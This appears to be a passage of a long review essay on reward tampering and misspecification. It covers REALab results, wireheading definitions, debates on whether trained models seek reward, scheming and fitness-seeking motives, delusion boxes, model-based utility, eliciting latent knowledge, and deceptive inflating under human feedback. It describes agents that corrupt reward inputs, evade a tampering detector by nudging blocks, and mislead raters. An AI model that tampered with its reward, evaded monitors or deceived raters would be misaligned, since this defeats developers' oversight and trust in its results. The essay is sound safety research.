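The third agent received advice as a score for each action, which already accounted for the action's long-term consequences. The agent chose the action with the highest immediate score. It gathered apples as intended until its route brought it next to a block, then picked the block up and carried it. Because it maximised each score separately, it had no reason to look for blocks. Agents of this kind tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm.

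The most useful comparison for the dispute over misspecification involves only the standard agent. Uesato and colleagues also trained it with the true reward sent over a protected channel, with the blocks still in the room. Separately, they tried adding a penalty for tampering to the reward. The table gives the share of episodes with tampering and the average return, measured by the true reward.

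| Reward function | Reward read from the blocks | Reward sent over a protected channel |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 78% tampering, return 1.0 | 6% tampering, return 14.8 |
| True reward with a penalty for tampering | 84% tampering, return 1.2 | 2% tampering, return 14.4 |

The agents in the top row have the same reward function and differ only in how the reward reaches them. The agent with the protected channel does the task well, and the agent that reads its reward from the blocks hardly does it at all. This directly demonstrates that an accurate reward is not enough. The 6% is probably a fair baseline for accidental tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed reward ever differed from the supplied reward by more than 10, and an agent can cause that by knocking into a block on its way to an apple.

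The bottom row tests the remedy claim. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering and penalised the agent according to the network's estimated probability of tampering. They also ended the episode if that probability passed one half, because the agent could otherwise keep tampering and override the penalty. When tested on a standard agent outside its training data, the network detected all tampering. But an agent trained against the network learned to alternate between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering an early end. The rise from 78% to 84% means little, because the standard agent's rate varied by about 20% between training runs. The penalty helped slightly where the channel was already protected, but it didn't stop the agent that read the blocks from tampering.

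A defender of the remedy claim can reply that the penalty was itself badly specified. Uesato and colleagues agree that a detector with no blind spots should be enough, but they worry that a single blind spot gives the agent a reason to find it. Still, part of the remedy was ending the episode, which limits what the agent can do next rather than changing the reward for its behaviour.

These results don't show how often agents tamper elsewhere. Agents can solve the REALab tasks without noticing the blocks, and when the blocks were too far from the apples, agents did not explore enough to discover that moving them increased their reward. The researchers had to adjust the distances in several experiments. This is a weakness of the platform, as they acknowledge, but it also suggests that the distance to a block can determine whether an agent learns to tamper, even when the reward function stays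 the same.

Real systems often separate the agent from its reward in a similar way. Kumar and colleagues point out that engineers often keep a robot physically apart from the machines that calculate its rewards, and that most simulators isolate the reward channel from the simulated world. An agent that learns only from data collected before it acts has little or no chance to tamper with that data. When these precautions prevent tampering, they do so without improving the reward specification. Kumar and colleagues expect them to become harder to maintain when the feedback comes from people the agent must talk to in order to do its job.

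### Every useful reward responds to the agent

An obvious objection is that every useful reward depends causally on the agent's actions, because a reward the agent could not affect would teach it nothing. The boat in the lagoon and an honest diamond collector both have causal access to their rewards. If every such agent has this access, it can hardly explain what is special about tampering. The only difference left is that some causal paths lead to rewards the designers didn't want, which sounds like misspecification again.

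An agent must be able to affect the outcome it is working on, but it need not be able to affect how that outcome becomes a reward. Everitt and Hutter describe tampering as changing the objective to match reality, whereas an agent normally changes reality to match the objective. The boat is changing reality when it sails in circles and collects the points that the game has always awarded for hitting those targets.

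Kumar and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages an economy. Its reward combines indicators such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. They acknowledge that any such list would leave out important things, and that the AI would probably game the reward by sacrificing them. They then assume that the combined measure does reflect human preferences accurately. Even then, the AI might influence how the unemployment surveys work, so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not.

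Suppose unemployment is 8%. A successful jobs programme would lower both the actual rate and the survey figure to 6%. The AI could also get a survey figure of 6% by changing the survey to count a quarter of unemployed people as employed. Both actions causally affect the reward, and both raise it by the same amount. Holding the economy fixed distinguishes them. At 8% actual unemployment, the original survey would show 8% and the altered one 6%. At 12%, the altered survey would show 9%. The jobs programme changes the economy, while altering the survey changes how the reward depends on the economy. A longer or better weighted list of indicators would not help, because by assumption nothing was wrong with the list.

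In another example, an AI runs a trading firm that holds hard-to-value assets, and its goal is net profit. The AI subtly changes the function that calculates profit, so the firm's books might show $1 million in assets that would sell for $10. The owners know exactly what they want and could detect the problem by regularly selling everything. But that would be expensive, so the firm may lose a great deal before anyone notices.

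However, influencing the mapping from outcome to reward is not always tampering. A statistician who repairs a faulty survey changes the mapping, as does a user who corrects a reward function. Everitt and Hutter therefore ask who initiated the change and whether it benefits the user. Ordinary actions can affect both the task and the mapping. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that learns from a satisfaction survey on its user's screen. Enlarging the text may help the user read, but it may also push some of the survey's questions out of view.

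The distinction is hardest to apply when the task is to satisfy the person who gives the feedback. An assistant might encourage its user to play addictive games, because a user who wants more of the same is easier to predict and please. Kumar and colleagues treat this as tampering and define the true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) draws the line differently. It studies language models that manipulate users into giving good ratings. Everitt and Hutter would class this as feedback tampering, but the paper calls it "feedback gaming". It argues that the models exploit flaws in how users already give ratings, and that "tampering" better fits deeper and more lasting effects, such as a change in what a user values. It adds that the same behaviour could be described mathematically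 as a modification of the user's reward function.

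## The case that the question is badly posed

If researchers can describe the same manipulation of a user as either gaming or tampering, they may be arguing about a label. Both sides also tend to assume that an agent trained on reward will seek it, which some researchers dispute. If either objection succeeded, researchers would need to restate the question before trying to answer it.

### One trick, two verdicts

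*Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019) describes an AI whose entire reward comes from a button. A human tester is supposed to press the button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI tricks the tester into pressing it. That looks like a clear case of wireheading. But suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers just want the inspector to press the button and go away. The AI runs the same software and plays the same trick, but now it is doing what its developers want. Armstrong concludes that there is no natural category of wireheading, only wireheading relative to a goal.

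A commenter proposed a definition that might avoid this problem. An agent would count as wireheading if it modified itself to set its reward to the maximum, so that nothing in the outside world made any difference to it. Armstrong replied that the definition also has to assume the developers don't want the reward at its maximum. Usually they don't, but a company might if it had asked an AI to find out whether its reward counter was secure.

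Everitt and Hutter's definition of function tampering has the same dependence. The user assumes certain conditions will hold, and hopes that if they do, the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of the conditions fail. Formally, the conditions are a set of state-action pairs that someone has to specify.

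Everitt and Hutter's grid with alterable settings has two conditions: the agent must not step on the settings, and it must not walk around the user who would correct them. An agent that avoids the user and then collects rocks under the faulty initial settings is therefore tampering, even if it never touches the settings. Without the condition about the user, the same detour would be an ordinary route, and the agent would be gaming a mistaken reward. Labelling certain tiles as the reward function is therefore not enough to identify function tampering, because, as Everitt and Hutter point out, someone must also state the conditions.

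Kumar and colleagues had a related difficulty with REALab. The platform measures exactly how far the blocks' reading departs from the reward the system sent, but they say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that "actively" tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions the blocks need to work. An agent might knock a block during random exploration, or the environment might move it anyway. An agent can also corrupt feedback that is irrelevant to the task and still perform well. The researchers recommend looking at corruption and performance together and comparing both with a baseline agent.

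In their magnification example, an assistant enlarges its user's text and so hides part of a survey. This affects both the user and the feedback, and the formal model doesn't separate the two effects because its states have no internal structure. Whoever builds the model has to decide which parts of the state produce the feedback.

Whether an agent is interfering with its feedback also depends on the type of feedback. Suppose an agent gives its supervisor inaccurate news. If the agent learns from the supervisor's approval, the news may corrupt the feedback, because the supervisor approves of things that a better-informed person would reject. The feedback may stay accurate if the agent learns from the supervisor's bank balance instead.

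### What the designers' wishes leave open

Misspecification depends on what the designers want just as much as tampering does. Gordon Seidoh Worley made a similar point in a comment on Armstrong's essay, saying that whether anyone is suffering from Goodhart's law also depends on the observer. The button example shows this dependence on what the designers want if a press counts as a reward of 1. The middle row adds a case in which the developers gave the tester bad instructions.

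| What the developers want | What the AI does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | Tricks the tester | 1 | 0 |
| Good behaviour | Behaves badly in a way that the tester's instructions count as good | 1 | 0 |
| The inspector's departure | Tricks the inspector | 1 | 1 |

The tampering disappears in the bottom row, but so does the misspecification, even in the wide sense, because the observed and intended rewards agree. Armstrong's example therefore gives no reason to reduce tampering to misspecification. If tampering were unreal because it depends on human wishes, misspecification would be unreal for the same reason.

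The developers' wishes and the gap between the rewards are the same in the top two rows, but in one the AI interfered with the tester's judgement, and in the other the tester followed wrong instructions. The developers' wishes determine whether there is a failure, and the causal path shows what kind of failure it is. Similarly, whether a village is in France depends on where people agreed to put the border, but once they have agreed, a surveyor can settle the matter.

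The same goes for the blocks in REALab, where the size of the error does not depend on what anyone wanted. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the tampering problem is well posed, although they lack a test for active tampering. Even in the magnification example, an experimenter could make a comparison by enlarging the text but leaving the survey at its old size. Any remaining improvement in the ratings would not come from the hidden questions.

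Naming the variables still takes judgement. Readers of Alex Turner's *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* discussed a model that was supposed to make a program run fast but overwrote the timer instead. One reader wasn't sure whether the model had attacked the reward or gamed the instruction to make a function return a low number, and so doubted that the distinction between the two was natural. Another suggested drawing the causal chain and marking where the model intervened. That reader thought the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of the function, but accepted that there would be edge cases. Either way, the model interfered with the measuring equipment, so this doubt affects the line between input tampering and function tampering more than the line between tampering and gaming.

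However, REALab lacks a test for active tampering, and no list of variables or conditions would supply one. Such a test concerns what the agent was pursuing, as does the other objection to the dispute.

### Reward as a training signal

Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained agent tries to get. He restricted the argument to policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that developers often use to train language models. In their basic form, these methods change a network's parameters θ after each action by

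Δθ = α · G_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t).

Here α is the step size, and G_t is the reward from time *t* onwards, with later rewards discounted. The last term is the direction of change that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t. Reward is a multiplier in the formula and determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces an action. The network need not receive the reward as an input, and the formula doesn't require the network to represent reward or want it.

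Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward comes, the robot's network is probably processing information about rubbish, bins and its own arm. The update therefore strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, reach for it", so Turner expects the robot to develop aims that concern rubbish.

A model can score highly without pursuing the score, which answers the objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want it. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* starts from a similar premise, that reinforcement learning tends to create models that systematically get high scores. But during the robot's training, reward always accompanies rubbish in the bin, so selecting for one also selects for the other. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing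 on their genes but did not make that their main aim.

A well-known experiment shows the same gap in a machine. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than seek the coin.

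Turner then supposes that the robot becomes capable enough to understand the button. It considers pressing the button but judges that plan by its current goals. It predicts that pressing would reinforce more pressing, and that a robot devoted to the button wouldn't pick up the rubbish. So it doesn't press the button, much as someone might refuse an addictive drug because they fear what it would make them want.

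Some learning algorithms have been proven to converge on the policy with the most reward, but Turner says that real agents don't meet the conditions of those proofs. The agents would have to explore far more thoroughly than is practical, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. An action that the agent never tries never gets a return G_t, so the update cannot reinforce it directly.

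This undercuts both accounts of why agents tamper. Africa and Ting proved that manipulation beats honest work for an agent that maximises observed reward. If the rubbish robot doesn't maximise observed reward, it may have no motive to press the button even if it can reach it. Such a robot also isn't optimising a badly chosen proxy, so Goodhart's law doesn't directly predict what it will do.

Everitt and Hutter avoid a direct conflict with Turner by limiting their claims. They define a reinforcement learning agent as any agent that optimises a reward signal, and say their focus is "solely on outer alignment". Outer alignment concerns the objective that developers use in training, while inner alignment concerns the aims that the trained model ends up with. Their diagrams can only rule incentives out, because an arrow from action to reward shows that the action can affect the reward, not that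 it will. Their results remain valid, but Turner's argument leaves open how many trained systems those results describe.

Causal access still matters on Turner's account, but mostly during training. If the robot bumps into the button while exploring and gets a reward, the update makes further bumping more likely. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can understand how pressing it would change the robot itself. The standard agent in REALab needed no concept of reward to form its habit of going straight to the blocks, and protecting the channel during training largely prevented that habit.

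A model could also interfere with its reward process for reasons unrelated to wanting reward. For example, it might seize the reward button to stop anyone from changing its aims. Here too, access would make the interference possible, however good the reward function is.

### Cohen's reply

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen suggests dropping the word "reward" because people use it in different ways. He imagines an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. In each game it must first find out what counts as success, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. The agent may be able to interfere with the physical process that produces this observation.

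Cohen gives the example of a chatbot that learns what its user wants from remarks such as "perfect, that's great". It might start aiming to hear those words, and a sufficiently capable version could then consider controlling what its microphone picks up. This is why he dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that more careful wording would avoid the problem.

He also finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to. He allows an exception for narrowly trained systems, such as a chess program that might treat winning as its only possible goal. Some people would say the program just wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say it is convinced that reward comes only from winning. He thinks these describe the same thing, but prefers his own description because it makes clear how strong a built-in bias the program needs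 to ignore every other explanation of its reward.

The agent that ran to the right would be a poor learner by this standard. Asked about a similar game with a star instead of a coin, Cohen said that a capable agent that found the star somewhere new should try the more plausible goal and then adjust to the result. It can adjust only if it still receives reward after training. He expects agents without that feedback to be of limited use in some settings.

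Cohen responds to the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is slow and can test a trait only by letting real people live with it. Sperm banks, for instance, haven't existed long enough for evolution to adapt human behaviour to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such a change and train the agent for it in advance. Cohen therefore expects future algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that earn less reward. He accepts that a weak selection process, with large gaps between updates, might not produce a reward maximiser in any meaningful sense.

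Turner and Cohen disagree less than they seem to, because they have different systems in mind. Cohen's reply is convincing for long-term planners that must keep working out what their task is, but less so for a model whose developers stop training it before release and never show it a score.

### When training might produce reward-seekers

Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument. In 2022 he thought an agent would probably learn about reward too late in training for reward to become its main aim. He now says he overlooked pretraining, in which a language model learns from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. Such a model already has the concept of reward, so reinforcement could strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a model that primarily seeks reward. He would count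 himself wrong if a model tried to influence the reward signal and also, in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, chose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward.

In the discussion under Turner's 2025 post, "seeking reward" has two meanings. One commenter used it to mean doing whatever would make the *untampered* reward function return a higher value. A model with that aim would exploit a faulty test but would have no reason to overwrite the result. The other meaning is pursuing the reward number itself, which a model with this aim would overwrite if it could. The commenter thought this difference would rarely matter, since models seldom get the chance to change the number. Another replied that developers who expected a model to pursue the number itself should put more effort into securing the reward function. If the distinction is right, the remedy claim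 could be true for one model and false for another with the same reward function and the same access, depending on what each had learned.

A comment on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay about how reward-seeking might emerge, describes someone who wants to be healthier and builds an AI that is rewarded according to their heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The AI may set its reward signal to infinity if it treats the reward process as something it can change, or force the user to exercise endlessly if it treats the process as fixed. The commenter adds that neither outcome requires planning, because an agent could stumble on a mild version of either behaviour and training could then reinforce it.

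Which aim will training produce? *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) starts from the idea that a pattern of thinking gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Imagine a coding model that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model. Three kinds of model could score equally well:

- a reward-seeker, which wants the reward itself;
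- a schemer, which wants something else in the long run and collects reward so that developers will keep it in use;
- a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing correct tests, special-casing faulty ones and pleasing the reward model.

Developers cannot tell from the models' scores which kind of model they have, so the answer depends on other considerations. Simplicity favours reward-seekers and schemers, because each has a single aim that applies everywhere. The large number of possible long-term goals also favours schemers. Habits suited to particular situations need less reasoning, which favours the patchwork. Pretraining also leaves a model with tendencies that later training may never remove.

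A misspecified reward can also help create the motive for tampering, even when the flaw itself has nothing to do with tampering. If some tests are wrong, a model that follows the developers' intentions will lose points on them, and training will tend to favour models that follow those intentions less faithfully.

Not all tampering reinforces itself, however. Suppose a model's goal is a high number in the log file where developers record its rewards. If it edits the log but not the reward used in training, the edit doesn't strengthen that goal. Training strengthens the goal only when the model raises the logged number in a way that also raises the reward used in training, such as passing more tests.

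A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motivations. Turner's robot uses this kind of reflection to decide not to press the button, so the selection model cannot be used to judge whether Turner is right about that step.

*Physics of RL* suggests that variety in training could tip the balance towards reward-seeking. Its mathematical model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. In simplified form, let *p* be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about how to get reward, and let *g* be the extra reward that those attempts earn on average. Then

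dp/dt = p(1 − p)g.

If *p* starts at 1% and *g* is 0.1, reward-seeking reaches half of all attempts after about 46 units of time. But the model's ordinary skills are improving too. If they catch up at time 20, *g* falls to zero and reward-seeking stays at about 7%. If the model instead trains in many environments, and reward-seeking learned in one carries over to the others so that it spreads five times as fast, it accounts for more than 99% of attempts by time 20.

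This illustration assumes that ordinary skills don't carry over in the same way. The essay's fuller version lets both kinds of skill improve and transfer, and still finds that more varied training favours reward-seeking if reward-seeking brings an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. The essay describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic and proposes experiments with language models to test them.

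Even if training favours models that care about their own selection, they need not care about reward in particular. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that other aims are about as plausible, and that they would lead to different behaviour when a model could tamper. A model that wanted reward in the current episode would exploit a bug that let it overwrite the reward value used in training, even if its code failed every test. A model that wanted developers to keep using it might leave the value alone, because they could replace it if they caught it tampering.

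Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" to tell such models apart. Developers would openly give a model control of its own training process inside an isolated system and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about current reward should do so if it believed the developers. But if they then trained the model until it passed, they might only teach it to distrust the offer, or replace a detectable aim with one that was harder to detect.

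## Whether a better reward function can prevent tampering with its inputs

Suppose training does produce an agent that maximises its reward. The claim that a better reward function would prevent tampering is then most plausible for input tampering, because the reward function keeps running after the agent has tampered. If the function gave fake diamonds a low value, the agent would receive that low value. But the function has to calculate reward from signals that the agent can change.

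### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) explores this problem with a thought experiment in which a delusion box sits between an agent and the world. The agent chooses a program, and the box runs each observation through it before the agent receives it. If the world sends oᵉ and the agent has chosen *d*, the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

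They then ask how four ideal agents would behave. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work, with r̄ below 1. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step. Honest work is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would always give the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box once

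p > 1/(2 − r̄).

The agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists if honest work brings 0.5 on average, and about 91% sure if honest work brings 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make the agent as sure as it needs to be.

A goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, but it judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If honest work takes 10 steps and the box can display a successful sequence in 3, the agent uses the box once *p* exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent gains utility by predicting its next observation correctly, so it makes the box produce something easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it wants observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible, and it learns little about the outside world from a sequence it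 wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments rather than full proofs. The arguments partly support the remedy claim, because all four agents have the same access to the box and a different objective is enough to keep one of them from relying on it. But designers who want diamonds can't simply give the agent a knowledge-seeking objective instead. The goal-seeking agent also shows that replacing a reward with a goal doesn't help if the agent checks the goal against observations it controls.

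### From observations to a model of the world

In 2011, the researcher Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that applies a fixed utility function to whole histories of actions and observations. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. Abram Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains that such an agent judges its plans with its current utility function instead of predicting what a reward device will output later. It therefore gains nothing by altering the device.

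A better reward function can still receive false inputs. Demski imagines a system that learns from examples to recognise successful bridge-building. It could play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera and register a success. The designers could add examples of this trick and label them as failures, but they would have to anticipate every other trick too, while the rest of the system kept learning.

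Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then uses the model to estimate what is happening out of sight. If *h* is the history, *q* is the model and *z* is a possible sequence of hidden states, the utility is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Each possibility counts in proportion to its probability under the model. Hibbard compares this with how he judges whether his dogs are happy. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, so he concludes that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film would change what he sees but not what he believes about his dogs.

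His simplest worked example has three hidden variables, each true or false, that follow a nearly regular pattern. The agent observes two of them and earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, but doing so would not improve the match and would make the third variable harder to guess. The pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, and an agent that keeps observing can correct its guesses after a break. If the agent overwrote its observations, its expected utility would fall towards 0.5, the value of a random guess, so it chooses not to.

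Hibbard shows this by example but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He also notes an exception. An agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic world no longer needs observations to predict what will happen, so it has no particular reason to protect them.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version of the argument. They split the state of the world into *d*, the distortion in the agent's sensors, and *x*, everything else. If utility depends only on *x*, the value of an action *a* is

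V(a) = Σ_x B(x | a) · u(x),

where B(x | a) is the probability the agent gives to *x* if it takes that action. The distortion *d* has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing from distortion itself.

A reward function defined over the state of the world can still reward tampering, because the sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function u(x, d) = d(u′(x)), which applies a distortion *d* to an undistorted reward u′(x). This function reaches its maximum in every state where *d* turns all rewards into 1, so an agent that maximises it will wirehead. Designers therefore have to pick out the right part of the state to reward. They have some room for error, because if distortion can change the utility by at most a small amount ε, the agent can gain at most ε from it.

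### A camera covered with diamonds

Everitt and Hutter later built a grid world in which an agent can tamper with its reward function's inputs. The reward function receives an image of the four tiles above and to the right of the agent, and gives 1 for each diamond it finds in the goal area. There is one real diamond. If the agent steps on a special tile, a fake diamond appears over one of the four tiles in the image, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The fake diamond stays in the same place in the image as the agent moves. Trying to add a fifth fake diamond clears them all.

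An honest agent pushes the diamond into the goal area and earns 1 per step. An agent that covers the lens with four pictures and walks to the goal area earns 4 per step, while the real diamond stays where it was. In a 20-step episode, a tampering agent that starts earning reward at step 12 collects 9 × 4 = 36, while an honest agent that starts at step 5 collects 16.

The designers might cap the reward at 1, since they know there is only one diamond. Tampering would then earn the same reward per step as doing the task, so the agent would choose whichever was quicker. A reward function that uses only the current image can't fix this, because it has to give a fake diamond and a real one the same reward if they produce the same image.

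The agent uses the reward function's camera to find its way around, which gives it one reason not to tamper with it. Everitt and Hutter point out that this reason disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate cameras.

### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function could instead use the full history of actions and observations, including any visits to the special tile. Everitt and Hutter show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids the input-tampering problem. Call the policy π* and define

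R(h) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one π* would have chosen, and 0 otherwise.

In the grid, the agent earns reward only if it takes one step up, then moves right, then stops. If it visits the special tile, it earns nothing for the rest of the episode.

This refutes anyone who says that no reward function could remove the incentive to tamper with inputs. But the proof is cheap, because the function contains a copy of the solution and no test for diamonds or tampering. Anyone who could write it could usually run π* directly and skip the learning, as Everitt and Hutter acknowledge. It would also give no reward for a better route that the designers hadn't thought of. The same construction could even reward a policy of covering the lens. It shows that a full record can single out one course of action, whereas designers need a function that recognises the finished task however the agent gets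 there. (Even the full record does not solve function tampering in general, because the original function can't penalise an agent that has replaced it.)

A more useful reward function for the grid might count only diamonds that the agent pushed into the goal area, and ignore any that appeared after a visit to the special tile. The agent could then choose its own route. But the designers can write this rule only because they know what the special tile does.

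Suppose instead that a robot guarding a diamond in an unfamiliar building flips an unlabelled switch, and its camera still shows the diamond. In one building, the switch controls a lamp in another room. In a second building, it replaces the live image with a recording, and a thief has taken the diamond. The robot's actions and observations are the same in both buildings, so a history-based function must give the same reward, *x*, in both. If the intended rewards are 1 in the first building and 0 in the second, and *x* is between them, the errors are 1 − *x* and *x*, which add up to 1 whatever value the designers choose.

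### Rewarding what the agent believes

A history can be very long, but an agent that plans ahead usually keeps a summary of it. This summary, called a belief state, holds the past information that the agent's model uses to predict future observations. Everitt and Hutter develop Hibbard's proposal by giving the reward function the belief state instead of the image.

In the grid, the agent begins with a clear lens and can learn where the diamond is. That information is still useful after the agent covers the lens, because a fifth picture would clear the lens and reveal the real tiles again. A model can therefore predict future images better if it keeps track of the real diamond while the lens is covered.

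A simplified belief state with two numbers, the number of real diamonds in the goal area and the number of pictures on the lens, shows how this affects the reward.

| | Honest work | Covered lens |
|---|---|---|
| Belief state | (1, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Reward based on the image | 1 | 4 |
| Reward based on believed real diamonds | 1 | 0 |
| Intended reward | 1 | 0 |

The reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly. Suppose the designers train it only on runs without tampering, in which the number of pictures is always 0. The rules "count the real diamonds" and "add the real diamonds and the pictures" would then fit the training data equally well. If the function learns the second rule, the belief state (0, 4) earns a reward of 4, and the agent again benefits from covering the lens.

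Everitt and Hutter describe this general failure as gaming, in which the agent enters belief states that the reward function evaluates incorrectly. In the example, the agent's beliefs are accurate, but the function gives them the wrong value. This is narrow misspecification, and the usual fix works, because one training example that assigns a reward of 0 to (0, 1) rules out the mistaken sum.

The meaning of the belief state also has to stay the same. In one predictive model, (0.9, 0.1) might mean that the agent is 90% sure of being in state 1, and in another that it is only 10% sure. If the model changes while the reward function doesn't, the function may start rewarding the opposite of what the designers wanted. An agent could exploit this by changing its own model. Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive by having the agent plan with its current model and ignore how later changes to the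 model would affect its actions. A better reward formula alone would not achieve this, because it requires changing how the agent plans.

Finally, the agent needs evidence about its progress. A belief state can't contain more information than the history behind it, so it can't distinguish the two buildings with the unlabelled switch. But the reward function can withhold reward until the agent's beliefs clearly show success, which would encourage the agent to look for evidence, as long as it can find some.

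These results support Everitt and Hutter's description of input tampering as a kind of gaming. When the agent covers the lens, the image-based reward function still runs as designed, but it gives a reward of 4 to a world state that should receive 0.

Designers still have a practical reason to treat input tampering separately. They can test a reward function by giving it any string of bits, but to test how the world state affects the image, they would have to arrange the world in many different ways. Everitt and Hutter (2018) also say in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that corrupted observations are harder to address than corrupted rewards or reward functions, partly because the corruption happens earlier in the causal chain, where nobody observes it directly.

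### Finding the diamond in the model

To reward real diamonds, designers need a model that represents diamonds and a way to find the diamonds in it. This is easy in chess, where the rules are known and designers can refer directly to positions on the board. It is harder in the physical world, because the agent must learn its model after the designers have written the utility function. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", that it can later match to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He thinks human designers will probably know enough about the world to write descriptions that work.

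The model may also be wrong. Hibbard acknowledges in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that errors in the model carry over into the utility function. But in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a reasonable reply to worries about inaccurate models, but designers may be unable to interpret even an accurate one.

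*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, poses this as an open problem. It describes a model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The model may represent the tampering internally in order to predict the footage, but training it to report the tampering is difficult.

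ARC considers two ways a reporting system might answer questions. A direct translator reports what the predictive model represents about the world. A human simulator predicts what a person would say after watching the camera footage. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares a world where a diamond is safe with one where someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to make it appear safe. The footage is identical, so the human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds.

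Training on human answers can favour the wrong system. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and miss the tampering in 10 of them. A human simulator could match all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator would match only 990. If the developers removed those 10 cases, the two systems would tie. Better-equipped labellers might catch more tampering, but a simulator could learn to predict their answers too.

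One correct label was enough to rule out the mistaken sum in the grid, but here the designers may be unable to provide the correct label because the tampering has fooled them too.

Demski describes a closely related problem, in which a system meant to learn what building a bridge means might instead learn to pick out the situations people labelled as bridge-building. This reading will always fit the training data at least as well as the intended one. Negative examples can't rule it out, because it matches whatever labels people give. Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything, where the two readings would give different answers. But people would first need to understand the AI's description of those worlds. ARC likewise sees the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

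### When raters see only part of the state

Similar problems arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human ratings to train the reward function. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) reports a proof by Lang and colleagues (2024) that this method can create two risks when raters see only part of the state. The agent may make its results look better than they are (deceptive inflating), or give up some real value to make a good result visible (overjustification).

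Suppose a success is worth 5 and a failure is worth 0. A rater who can't see the result assumes that success and failure are equally likely and gives it 2.5. An agent that has failed can raise its rating from 0 to 2.5 by hiding the result. An agent that has succeeded out of sight also gets only 2.5. If it spends 1 unit of real value on displaying the success, its rating rises to 4, but the outcome is now worth 4 instead of 5. The rater hasn't made a mistake in either case, since 2.5 is a sensible estimate of a result they can't see.

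Experiments have since supported the concern about deception. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* cites two 2024 studies, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, as evidence that training on human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. The paper itself examines whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals might block information for that person's benefit. If such cases occur, a blanket penalty for changing what people see would discourage some helpful actions. The reward function would have to score interference by its effects on the world, which again requires accurate inputs about those effects.

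The reduction therefore holds quite well for input tampering. The reward function still runs but gives the wrong value to an outcome, which is misspecification even in the narrow sense. A better function can remove the incentive if honest work leaves evidence that tampering can't reproduce, and if the designers can make the function use that evidence. In the building where the switch replaces the live image, that evidence is missing, and rewriting the function can't supply it. A second camera might, if the robot can't tamper with that camera too.

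## Whether any reward function can prevent its own replacement

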